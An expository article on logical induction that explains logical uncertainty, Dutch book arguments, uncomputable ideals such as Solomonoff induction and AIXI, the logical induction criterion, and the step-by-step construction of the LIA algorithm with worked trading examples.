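# Logical induction as an ideal of reasoning that a program can provably meet

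## What problem does logical induction address?

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, introduced it in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which states a condition that such probabilities should satisfy and proves that a computer program can satisfy it. The theory belongs to agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical accounts of good reasoning and good decisions, but the problem is older. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about it in 1950, as did Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking in 1967.

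### The coin and the digit

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the subject with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone may know exactly which program the computer runs and still not know what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, in which case they have to look at the coin, because thinking harder will not help. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which the person has never calculated. The definition of π already fixes that answer, so a short computation can find it without any new observation of the world.

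Uncertainty about things like the coin is empirical. Logical uncertainty is about facts that definitions and axioms already settle but the reasoner has not yet worked out.

People deal with logical uncertainty all the time, often by using numbers. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks for the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one tenth, even though the digit is not random and nobody, when Yuan wrote, had proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π. Yuan also considers a very large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors. A reasonable first guess at the probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, which is about 1 in 230 for a number of a hundred digits. Mathematicians held opinions of this sort about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, for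 more than a century and a half, although whether it was true never changed. The Innovation Insights reported in *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) that a proof passed independent verification in November 2026.

### Why probability theory does not cover the case

Probability theory is the natural tool for uncertainty, with Bayes' theorem as the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, but its laws do not allow a probability of one tenth for the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Suppose φ is true. Then "1+1=2 implies φ" is also true, since an implication with a true conclusion always holds. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A does. So φ must be at least as probable as 1+1=2, which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to "not φ" forces the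 probability of φ to be 0.

Yuan puts the point more generally. An assignment of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* if it meets three conditions:

- a tautology has probability 1;
- logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities;
- the probability of any sentence A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

A coherent reasoner that accepts the axioms of arithmetic must give every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof, because every theorem is equivalent to a tautology once the axioms are taken as given. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The reasoner can be unsure only about arithmetical sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and these never include claims about what a particular digit of π is. It also can't change its mind by thinking longer and proving something new, which is the most ordinary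 way to change one's mind in mathematics.

One fix is to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B. Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967, and others have since. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is when a reasoner needs them. Requiring only that the probabilities eventually be correct is too weak for a similar reason. A reasoner could assign 100% both to the claim that a slow program outputs 0 on input 7 and to the claim that it outputs 1 on input 7, correct itself when the program finished, and still meet the requirement. A good reasoner would notice much earlier that the two claims can't both be true.

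### The Dutch book argument

One argument for the laws of probability, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats probabilities as betting prices. A reasoner who gives a sentence probability p is willing to buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A Dutch book is a set of trades at these prices on which the reasoner loses money whatever happens.

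Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/3 to heads and 1/3 to not-heads. The reasoner then considers a third of a dollar a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on either outcome. A bookie buys three tickets on each outcome, for $2 in total. Three of the six tickets pay however the coin lands, so the bookie collects $3 and the reasoner loses $1. If the two prices had added up to more than $1, the bookie would have sold the tickets instead.

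The example generalizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, axiom by axiom, how to construct bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose prices break the axioms of probability. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly that no set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms.

The recipe for logical truths is the one that causes trouble for a limited reasoner. If the reasoner sells a ticket on a logical or necessary truth for less than $1, the bookie buys it and keeps the difference. For example, if the reasoner prices φ at ten cents, a bookie who has computed the digit can buy the ticket and gain 90 cents if the digit is a 7, or sell the ticket and keep the ten cents if it isn't. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookie needs only one logical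 fact that the reasoner lacks. A reasoner must therefore know every logical fact to be safe from every Dutch book.

That is a lot to ask, and it is not clear that a sensible reasoner should want it. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967) opens with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The test can also favor bad habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an agent who must name odds on a sentence that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. An intermediate price may reflect her evidence best, but it exposes her to a sure loss, which a rash guess of 0 or 1 has a chance of escaping. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that rational degrees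 of belief can differ from betting odds. Hacking and Eells wanted to keep the connection with betting and weaken the test.

No program can pass the full test of coherence. Suppose some program P did assign coherent probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic, with probability 1 for every theorem. Write a second program, D, that contains a copy of P and (by a standard construction) a copy of its own code. D runs P on the sentence "D outputs 0". If the probability is above one half, D outputs 1. Otherwise D outputs 0. Since D always finishes, arithmetic can prove what it outputs. If P gave the sentence more than one half, the sentence is false and should have had probability 0. If P gave it one half or less, the sentence is a theorem and should have had probability 1. So P was not coherent, and anyone who runs D to the end can find bets at P's odds that are sure to make money.

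### What a program can and cannot compute

This is a stronger kind of failure than running out of time. A function is *computable* if some program, given any input, eventually stops and outputs the answer. A real number, such as a probability, is computable if some program, given any n, returns a fraction within 2^−n of the true value (Kusum, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*). The 10^100th digit of π is computable, although nobody has the resources to compute it by any method Yuan knew of.

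A function is *limit-computable* if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the answer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call such a program an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any time and get a preliminary answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

The standard example is the question of whether a given program will ever halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program answers this correctly in every case. It is easy, however, to start with the guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it halts. This guess changes at most once and ends up right. But while the guess is still "no", running the program doesn't show whether it will run forever or just needs more time, and the wait can be extremely long even for tiny programs. According to Quanta Magazine's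 *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), the search for the longest-running simple program has reached running times that nobody could physically write out in standard mathematical notation.

*Uncomputable* means that no program outputs the answer. The halting question is uncomputable but limit-computable. For some harder functions, no program can even produce a series of guesses that converges to the answer.

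Computability doesn't take into account how many steps a computation needs. The usual dividing line between feasible and infeasible computations is *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2^n, which grows exponentially, is about 10^30.

### Two ideals that no program can compute

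The best-known mathematical ideals of reasoning are uncomputable. One of them, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an ideal method for predicting the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Every program that might be printing the sequence counts as a hypothesis, and a program p that is |p| bits long has weight 2^−|p|, so a 10-bit program weighs about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, and the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Leike and Hutter cite a bound for data from any computable source. If a predictor that knew the source would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of the order of √E. But no program can compute these predictions exactly. Finding M(x) would require knowing which programs will ever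 print x, and a program that hasn't printed x yet may still do so. Running all the programs for longer can only add weight, so estimates of M(x) rise toward the true value. A prediction divides one rising estimate by another, so it can move in either direction, and Kusum notes that such predictions are in general only limit-computable. Kusum traces the difficulty to the choice of hypotheses. No program can list exactly the computable probability distributions, so Solomonoff's theory admits a wider class that a program can list, and the best predictor for that wider class is uncomputable.

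AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are environments that respond to actions, weighted by a prior like Solomonoff's. It chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, averaged over all the environments and assuming that its later actions will also be the best ones. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI as originally defined is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and it is hard to determine whether they do. The other is that Hutter's formula for an infinite future assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter avoided both obstacles by changing the formula and accepting actions whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and the resulting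 agent is limit-computable. Another variant, reflective AIXI, also has an anytime algorithm, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the variant's main limitation as still assuming unbounded computation.

Neither ideal helps much with the digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues describe Solomonoff's theory of good reasoning as assuming logical omniscience, and AIXI inherits the assumption. Each is also a single mathematical object that a real program can at best approximate. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal for a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. AIXI in its original form doesn't meet that requirement, and even an ideal that meets it may be one that no program ever attains.

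Garrabrant and colleagues kept the Dutch book test but limited the bookie, roughly speaking, to betting strategies that run in polynomial time, and they proved that a program can pass this test. Their ideal is a property that a program either has or lacks. The broader question is whether a program can actually meet an ideal of reasoning, or even an ideal for a whole agent that acts.

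## What exactly does the criterion require?

Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026), describes the weakened Dutch book test roughly as follows. If a trader runs in polynomial time and can lose only a limited amount, then trading at the reasoner's prices must not let it gain without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues build up the full definition in stages. It also specifies what a trader may do and what a share is worth while its sentence is still unproved.

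### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

A *market* is a program that takes a day number n and a sentence φ and outputs a price Pₙ(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. A share in φ is the $1 ticket from the Dutch book argument, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A market doesn't have to satisfy any other condition, so even a program that prices every sentence at 50 cents forever is a market.

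The prices represent beliefs that the reasoner has written down. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this choice with sums of 1s. Most people know at once that "1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count the 1s in a long sum before they can tell whether it is even. Setting new prices each day separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time.

A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) provable in at most n characters. The process is like a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner's task is to price sentences sensibly before they appear on the list.

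A *world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and respects Boolean logic, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true, "not A" is true exactly when A is false, and so on.

This standard is lenient because Boolean logic covers only how "and", "or" and "not" join simpler sentences. On an early day, there can be a plausible world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8, since these are separate sentences and the list may not yet rule out the pair. There can even be one in which a claim holds for every number but fails for the number 3. The list rules out such worlds as it grows. The leniency makes it possible for a program to apply the standard. For any finite set of sentences, the program can go through every combination of true and false and discard those that conflict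 with the list.

### Trades and traders

On day n a trader places orders at that day's prices. If it buys s shares in φ, the worth of the trade in a world W is

s × (W(φ) − Pₙ(φ)),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. A negative s means that the trader sells. Suppose, for example, that a trader buys 3 shares in φ at 40 cents and sells 2 shares in ψ at 30 cents, which costs it 60 cents on balance. The trade then has four possible worths:

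| φ | ψ | Worth of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 3 × 0.60 − 2 × 0.70 = $0.40 |
| true | false | 3 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.30 = $2.40 |
| false | true | −3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.70 = −$2.60 |
| false | false | −3 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.30 = −$0.60 |

Every trade is worth zero when the reasoner's own probabilities are used in place of the truth values, so the reasoner regards all trades as fair. The trader is certain to profit only if the deductive process rules out the worlds in which the trader loses.

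A *trading strategy* for day n gives the number of shares to order in each sentence as a formula, which may use any price up to and including day n. The formula can combine fractions and prices using addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that never divides by anything smaller than 1. Such formulas are always continuous, meaning a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order.

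One of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples is a trading strategy that compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". It buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, and that number equals the gap between the two prices in dollars. If the prices are 40 and 60 cents, it buys a fifth of a share at 40 and sells a fifth of a share at 60. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the holdings cancel and the trader gains 4 cents. The strategy doesn't require estimating how likely φ is or knowing what it means.

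A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if some program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so the program has more time on later days. Each strategy is a formula, and the time limit applies to writing it, before the prices are filled in. The program doesn't receive the deductive process's list, so it has to use part of its time to recompute whatever it needs from the list.

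### Exploitation

To assess a trader on day n, add up all its trades so far and value the total in every world that is plausible on that day. Doing this for every day gives one large set of possible net worths:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n },

where Tᵢ is the trade that the trader makes on day i. The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is the requirement that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a *logical inductor* over the given deductive process.

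Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and its shares are still worthless in some plausible world, so its lowest plausible net worth is −$49.50. Listing the sentence on day 100 rules out that world. All 100 shares are now worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader is $50 ahead. From then on it gains 50 cents a day from the reasoner behind the market. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −$49.50 and has no upper limit.

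A trader can exploit a market without ever holding a share that pays out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider it incomplete to picture the reasoner as a dealer who must pay $1 on each share when a proof appears. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares in φ at 20 cents and 10 shares in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At first there may be a plausible world in which both sentences are false and the trader is down $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world. The shares are then worth at least $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, although no proof of φ or of ψ will ever appear. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market.

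### Why losses need a limit and gains must not have one

If the definition of exploitation dropped the lower bound, no market could meet the criterion. Suppose one trader buys a share every day in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, while another sells one. On a day when the price is p, the buyer gains 1 − p in the worlds where the sentence is true, and the seller gains p in the worlds where it is false. These gains add up to $1 a day, so whatever the prices are, at least one trader's best case grows without limit. With the lower bound, neither trader exploits a market whose price stays at 50 cents, for instance, because each trader's worst case also falls without limit.

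The size of the bound doesn't matter, because a trader that risks a million dollars for unlimited gains could divide all its orders by a million and still make unlimited gains while risking only one dollar. A similar rule appears in the theory of algorithmic randomness, where a sequence of bits counts as random if no gambler of a certain kind can get rich by betting on it. *Probabilistic vs deterministic gamblers* (2021) describes a gambler who stakes money on one bit at a time and may not go into debt.

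A reasoner can meet the criterion without knowing every logical fact, because a trader exploits the market only if its gains are unlimited. The bookie who knows the digit of π and makes 90 cents on one bet does not exploit the market. But if the reasoner left the price at ten cents forever, a trader with the right digit written into its program could bet every day and gain without limit.

### Why proofs decide what a trader is worth

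Valuing shares by whether their sentences are true would be simpler, but the axioms leave some sentences unsettled, and a program has no general way to tell in advance whether the rest are true. Valuing shares by the cash paid out would miss the arbitrage between φ and ψ.

Valuing holdings by plausible worlds puts well-informed traders at a disadvantage. A trader may know a method that generates only theorems, but each theorem it buys counts as a possible loss until the deductive process lists it. Suppose it buys one new theorem a day at 50 cents, and the proof of the nth theorem appears only on day 2^n. Its unproved holdings pile up much faster than the proofs come in, so its possible net loss grows without limit and it doesn't exploit the market. It could exploit the market by buying one share, waiting for the proof, and only then buying the next.

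The definition is much looser about gains, which count if they appear in any plausible world. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a forum post, draws an awkward consequence from this. Suppose prices never change, and consider an endless sequence of 0s and 1s about which the deductive process reveals nothing. The prices of the 1,024 possibilities for the first ten digits must add up to $1, or a trader could profit from the discrepancy, so at least one possibility costs no more than a tenth of a cent.

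A trader works through the possibilities for one digit, two digits, three digits and so on. Because prices are constant, it can sell each holding for what it paid before spending up to a dollar on the next, so it never risks more than a dollar. When it reaches the cheapest ten-digit possibility, it can buy 1,024 shares, so there is a plausible world in which it is $1,023 ahead. This possible profit grows without limit for longer strings, so the trader exploits the market.

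The argument applies to any constant prices, including the limits of a logical inductor's own prices. A reasoner that used those limits as its prices from the start would fail the criterion. The post treats this as evidence that the criterion is too strong and suggests two weaker definitions of exploitation. The result is odd but not fatal to the criterion, since no program could output the limiting prices, because they are coherent and give every theorem probability 1.

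### A sentence about its own price

The rule that orders must be continuous deals with self-reference. Sentences of arithmetic can describe programs, and a market is a program, so for each day n there is a sentence χ that amounts to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents".

If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, one could buy a share in χ when the price is below 50 cents and sell a share otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 51 cents. If it is 50 cents, χ is false and the trader keeps the 50 cents from the sale. The reasoner loses at least 50 cents at every possible price. The trader could wait for the deductive process to settle χ, then repeat the trade with a later day's version of χ, and so exploit any market.

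A continuous trader can't do this. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less and sell one share at 51 cents or more, but in between its order must pass gradually from buying to selling, so at some price the order is zero. If that price is 50 cents, the reasoner can set it and lose nothing to this trader. The price is still wrong in a sense, since χ is false at 50 cents, but the trader has made no trade to profit from. The change from buying to selling can be arbitrarily steep, as long as it isn't a sudden jump. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule to mean that traders see prices only to a finite precision.

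Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if each day's sentence says its own price that day will be below a fixed threshold, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences converge to that threshold. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price on late days is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell on which side it will fall. The proportion of these sentences that have been true keeps returning to values near 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and vice versa, so the person's opinion ends up hovering around 80%.

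### Why traders need a time limit

A trader with unlimited time could get around the continuity rule. The market's prices come from a program, so the trader could run that program to learn the day's price for χ in advance, then place a flat order to buy or sell one share. This order is continuous because it doesn't respond to the prices. The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time, as before, and could exploit any program's prices this way.

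So the traders must not be able to compute the market's prices. The definition limits how long traders can run, but lets the market take any finite amount of time to compute each day's prices. For a deductive process that covers arithmetic, the argument also implies that no logical inductor computes its prices in polynomial time. If one did, an efficiently computable trader could run the same computation and exploit it.

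Randomness theory also admits only betting strategies that meet some standard of computability, for a related reason. *Randomness?* (2019) points out that every sequence of bits has some betting strategy that succeeds on it. If a random sequence had to defeat every strategy, there would be no random sequences.

### What could be different

The choice of polynomial time is mostly a convention. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that it is not crucial to the definition and that they use it for its convenient mathematical properties. For example, running two polynomial-time programs one after the other still takes polynomial time. Allowing traders only about n² steps would give a weaker standard, which faster but "dumber" markets could meet.

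*logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, another forum post, shows that the exact time limit on traders matters little and mostly sets the timescale. It sketches a proof that an ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day 2^(2^n) for each n) form a logical inductor against traders that may use exponential time. These days are so far apart that by the nth one, a polynomial-time trader has had time to do an exponential-time trader's nth calculation.

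Other details are just as flexible. The formulas for orders could come from a narrower or wider family. Instead of seeing prices, traders could receive random truth values, with each sentence's price as its probability of being true. The sentences need not be about mathematics either. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that they could describe the pixels of a webcam image. The deductive process would then report what the camera showed, and the market would learn to predict it.

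The comparison of limited losses with unlimited gains is much harder to give up. Some substitute for continuity is also much harder to give up, because it guarantees a price at which a trader has no reason to trade. Garrabrant and colleagues think that a market needs something like continuity to have accurate beliefs about itself. Their framework also needs a program that can list the traders one after another, because the algorithm that they prove to be a logical inductor goes through this list and considers more traders each day.

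## How can a program be proved to meet it?

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program and prove that it meets the logical induction criterion. The program, LIA (short for "logical induction algorithm"), takes any deductive process and outputs market prices each day that no efficiently computable trader exploits. LIA combines three smaller programs. MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader, Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, and TradingFirm merges all the efficiently computable traders into one.

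### Denying profit to one trader

A market can easily beat a single trader if it has the trader's program and moves last. In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026), a trader must decide how many shares of an asset to hold before the next price appears. The market runs the trader's program to predict that decision, then lowers the price if the trader owns shares and raises it if the trader has sold borrowed shares to bet on a fall.

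For example, suppose a trader holds one share in the first period, sells one borrowed share in the second and then stops. If the price starts at 100, falls 10% to 90 and then rises 10% to 99, the trader loses 10 and then 9. So no program can guarantee a profit on every series of prices.

Svozil's market defeats only the trader whose program it contains, and another trader may do well on the same prices. A logical inductor has a harder task because it has to defeat every efficiently computable trader at once. It also can't wait for a trader to settle on a fixed trade before setting prices, because a trader's order is a formula that depends on the day's prices. The market therefore has to find prices at which the trader doesn't profit even after responding to them.

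### MarketMaker

MarketMaker starts with one trader's order for the day, in the form of a formula, and the prices of all earlier days. Suppose for now that the order concerns a single sentence φ. At price p the trader orders d(p) shares, where a negative number means a sale. MarketMaker's proof relies on a rule for adjusting the price:

new price = old price + shares ordered, cut off at 0 and 1.

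In symbols, the rule sends p to max(0, min(1, p + d(p))). Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the rule pushes the price up when the trader wants to buy and down when the trader wants to sell.

A price that the rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. If the trader orders nothing at a fixed point, the trader gains nothing. If the trader buys, the price must already be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it, and a share is worth at most $1. If the trader sells, the price must already be zero, since otherwise the rule would lower it, so the trader receives nothing for the share. The trader therefore can't gain at a fixed point, whether φ is true or false.

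If d is continuous, a fixed point must exist. The rule can't lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1, so a plot of the new price against the old one starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal and ends on or below it. Since the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere.

Real orders can involve many sentences, and the order for one sentence can depend on the prices of others. The prices of k sentences form a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the rule, applied to every sentence at once, maps each point of the cube to a point in the cube. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At that point the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so the whole trade is worth zero or less in every world. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, describes this as finding the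 trader's "fair prices" for the day. Defensive forecasting, an earlier prediction method, also relies on finding a forecast at which an opponent whose bets vary continuously with the forecast cannot gain.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find a fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to one. The previous section described a trader that buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, in amounts equal to the gap between their prices. If the prices start at 40 and 60 cents, the rule changes them to 60 and 40, then back again, forever. Yet the rule has many fixed points for this trader, because the trader orders nothing when the two prices are equal.

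Another difficulty is that the prices at a fixed point may not be fractions. A trader who orders ½ − p² shares at a price of p dollars stops trading only at 1/√2, or about 70.71 cents, which no fraction equals exactly. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of fractional prices one after another and stops at the first list for which the trade on day n gains at most 2^−n dollars in every world. On day 5 this limit is about 3 cents. A price of 70 cents would pass, because the trader would buy a hundredth of a share and could gain at most 0.3 cents. On day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, so 70 cents would fail but 70.7 cents would pass.

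This search always ends. The order involves finitely many sentences, so there are finitely many combinations of true and false to consider, and MarketMaker can compute the trade's value in each. The highest of these values changes continuously with the prices and is zero or less at the fixed point, so it stays below 2^−n in some small region around that point. Every such region contains fractional prices, and the search eventually reaches one of them.

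The condition limits the gain from the trade, so at these approximate prices a trader can still buy a small amount at a middling price, as the purchase at 70 cents shows. Fletcher's claim that the trader buys only within 2^−n of $1 and sells only within 2^−n of zero is therefore slightly too strong.

The tolerances for successive days are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and their sum over any number of days is less than 1. If MarketMaker sets the prices every day, the trader's total gain therefore stays below $1 in every world, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

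### A trader with no settling price

Brouwer's theorem requires the adjustment rule to be continuous. Suppose the abrupt trader from the previous section, which buys one share below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise, trades in an ordinary sentence φ. The adjustment rule then moves every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to zero, so it leaves no price unchanged.

An approximate search doesn't help. At a price below 50 cents, the trader gains more than 50 cents if φ is true, and at 50 cents or above, it gains at least 50 cents if φ is false. The tolerance is 25 cents on day 2 and shrinks after that, so from day 2 on MarketMaker would search forever. This happens for any sentence φ, whether or not it is self-referential.

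### Two traders and one price

MarketMaker deals with only one trader, but a weighted sum of several traders' orders is also a trader's order. Suppose that, at price p, one trader orders 0.8 − p shares of φ. It buys below 80 cents and sells above. Another trader orders 0.2 − p shares, so it buys below 20 cents and sells above. If the 80-cent trader has twice the weight of the 20-cent trader, the combined order is

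⅔ × (0.8 − p) + ⅓ × (0.2 − p) = 0.6 − p,

and the price settles at 60 cents. This is the average of 80 and 20 cents with weights of 2 to 1. Neither trader is satisfied at that price. The 80-cent trader buys 0.2 shares and the 20-cent trader sells 0.4 shares, but after weighting, the two orders cancel:

| | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| 80-cent trader | 0.2 × 40 = 8 cents | −0.2 × 60 = −12 cents |
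| 20-cent trader | −0.4 × 40 = −16 cents | 0.4 × 60 = 24 cents |
| Combined, with weights ⅔ and ⅓ | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the two traders do this every day with a new sentence, all the sentences are true, and the deductive process lists each one the day after the trade. The price of each new sentence is 60 cents, and the combined trader never gains anything. But the 80-cent trader gains 8 cents a day without limit, and its net worth never falls below −12 cents, so it exploits the market. This doesn't show in the combined order because the 20-cent trader's losses cancel out the 80-cent trader's gains.

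### Budgeter

Budgeter solves this problem by making sure that bad traders run out of money. It gives a trader a budget of b dollars. Each day, for every plausible world, it works out how much money the trader has left and how much the day's trade could lose. If the trade could lose more than the trader has left, Budgeter shrinks the whole order until the trader can afford it. The exact rule multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of

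1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + G(W))),

where G(W) is the worth of the trader's past trades in W and L(W) is the amount that the new trade would lose there. L(W) depends on the day's prices, which MarketMaker hasn't set yet, so the result is again a formula. It uses only the operations that traders may use, so it is still continuous.

If a trader's original orders, before any shrinking, would have lost b dollars or more in some plausible world on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders rather than shrinking them.

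With Budgeter, a trader never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world. If the trader's losses would always have stayed below b anyway, Budgeter doesn't change its trades. By definition, a trader that exploits a market has some limit on its losses, so with a large enough budget b it trades exactly as before and still exploits the market.

In the example, suppose each trader has a budget of $1. The 20-cent trader loses 16 cents a day for six days, which leaves it with 4 cents. On day 7 Budgeter shrinks that trader's order so that it can lose only those 4 cents, and the price settles at about 73 cents. From day 8 the 20-cent trader is out of the market and the price is 80 cents. The 80-cent trader has gained 50 cents by then and has no reason to trade at that price.

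A price of 80 cents is still too low for sentences that are always true. Suppose a new trader, which orders 1 − p shares, joins with half the weight of the 80-cent trader. The price rises to about 87 cents. The 80-cent trader is now selling shares in true sentences and loses almost a cent a day. After about 170 days it has lost its earlier gains and its budget, and the price rises to $1. No part of the program looked for a pattern. The market learned it because the traders that bet against it went broke, leaving only the one that bet on it.

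### TradingFirm

TradingFirm applies this method to all efficiently computable traders, so it needs a list of them. No program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use a standard trick. They list all pairs of a program and a polynomial f(n), such as n² + 5. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for at most f(n) steps and uses its output if that is a valid trading strategy. Otherwise, the trader for that pair orders nothing. Every pair therefore gives an efficiently computable trader, and every efficiently computable trader is on the list, paired with a polynomial that allows it enough time.

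The kth trader on the list joins on day k. TradingFirm makes a copy of it for each budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars and gives that copy a weight of 2^−(k+b). The firm's order for the day is then

Σₖ Σ_b 2^−(k+b) × (order of trader k with budget b).

At any budget, each trader has twice the weight of the next one on the list, as in the example. TradingFirm needs a copy of each trader with every budget because some traders have to risk a lot before they start to win, and there is no general way to know in advance how much.

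The weights add up to 1 and shrink fast enough to limit the firm's losses. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, or 2^−(k+b) × b dollars after weighting. These maximum losses add up to $2 over all traders and budgets, so the firm never loses more than $2 in any plausible world.

A program can add up infinitely many copies by reducing them to a finite sum. Only n traders have joined by day n, and for each of them, TradingFirm can use the formulas to compute an upper limit on what the trader could have lost by that day at any prices. All of the trader's copies with budgets above that limit place the same order, since their budgets don't restrict them yet. TradingFirm replaces them with a single copy that has their total weight.

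### The existence theorem

LIA runs TradingFirm and MarketMaker in turn. On day n, TradingFirm uses the prices of days 1 to n − 1 to write the formula for the firm's order. MarketMaker then takes that formula and finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world. These are LIA's prices for the day:

LIAₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁).

Any sentence not in the firm's order gets a price of zero, so a finite list is enough to record each day's prices.

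The theorem is that LIA is a logical inductor for any deductive process it receives. The proof starts by assuming that some efficiently computable trader, at position k on the list, exploits LIA's prices. TradingFirm leaves out this trader's trades before day k, but there are finitely many of them and their total worth is bounded, so the trader would still exploit the market without them. Its losses are also bounded, so some copy of the trader has a budget b above that bound and makes all of the remaining trades in full.

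Let G be the net worth of this copy in some plausible world. All the other copies together lose at most $2 after weighting, so the net worth of the whole firm in that world is at least

2^−(k+b) × G − 2.

The number 2^−(k+b) may be tiny, but it is fixed. If G can be as large as one likes, then so can the net worth of the firm. The firm's losses never exceed $2, so the firm exploits the market as well. But MarketMaker has kept the firm's total gain below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. This is a contradiction, so no efficiently computable trader exploits LIA. (The same inequality shows that G always stays below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.)

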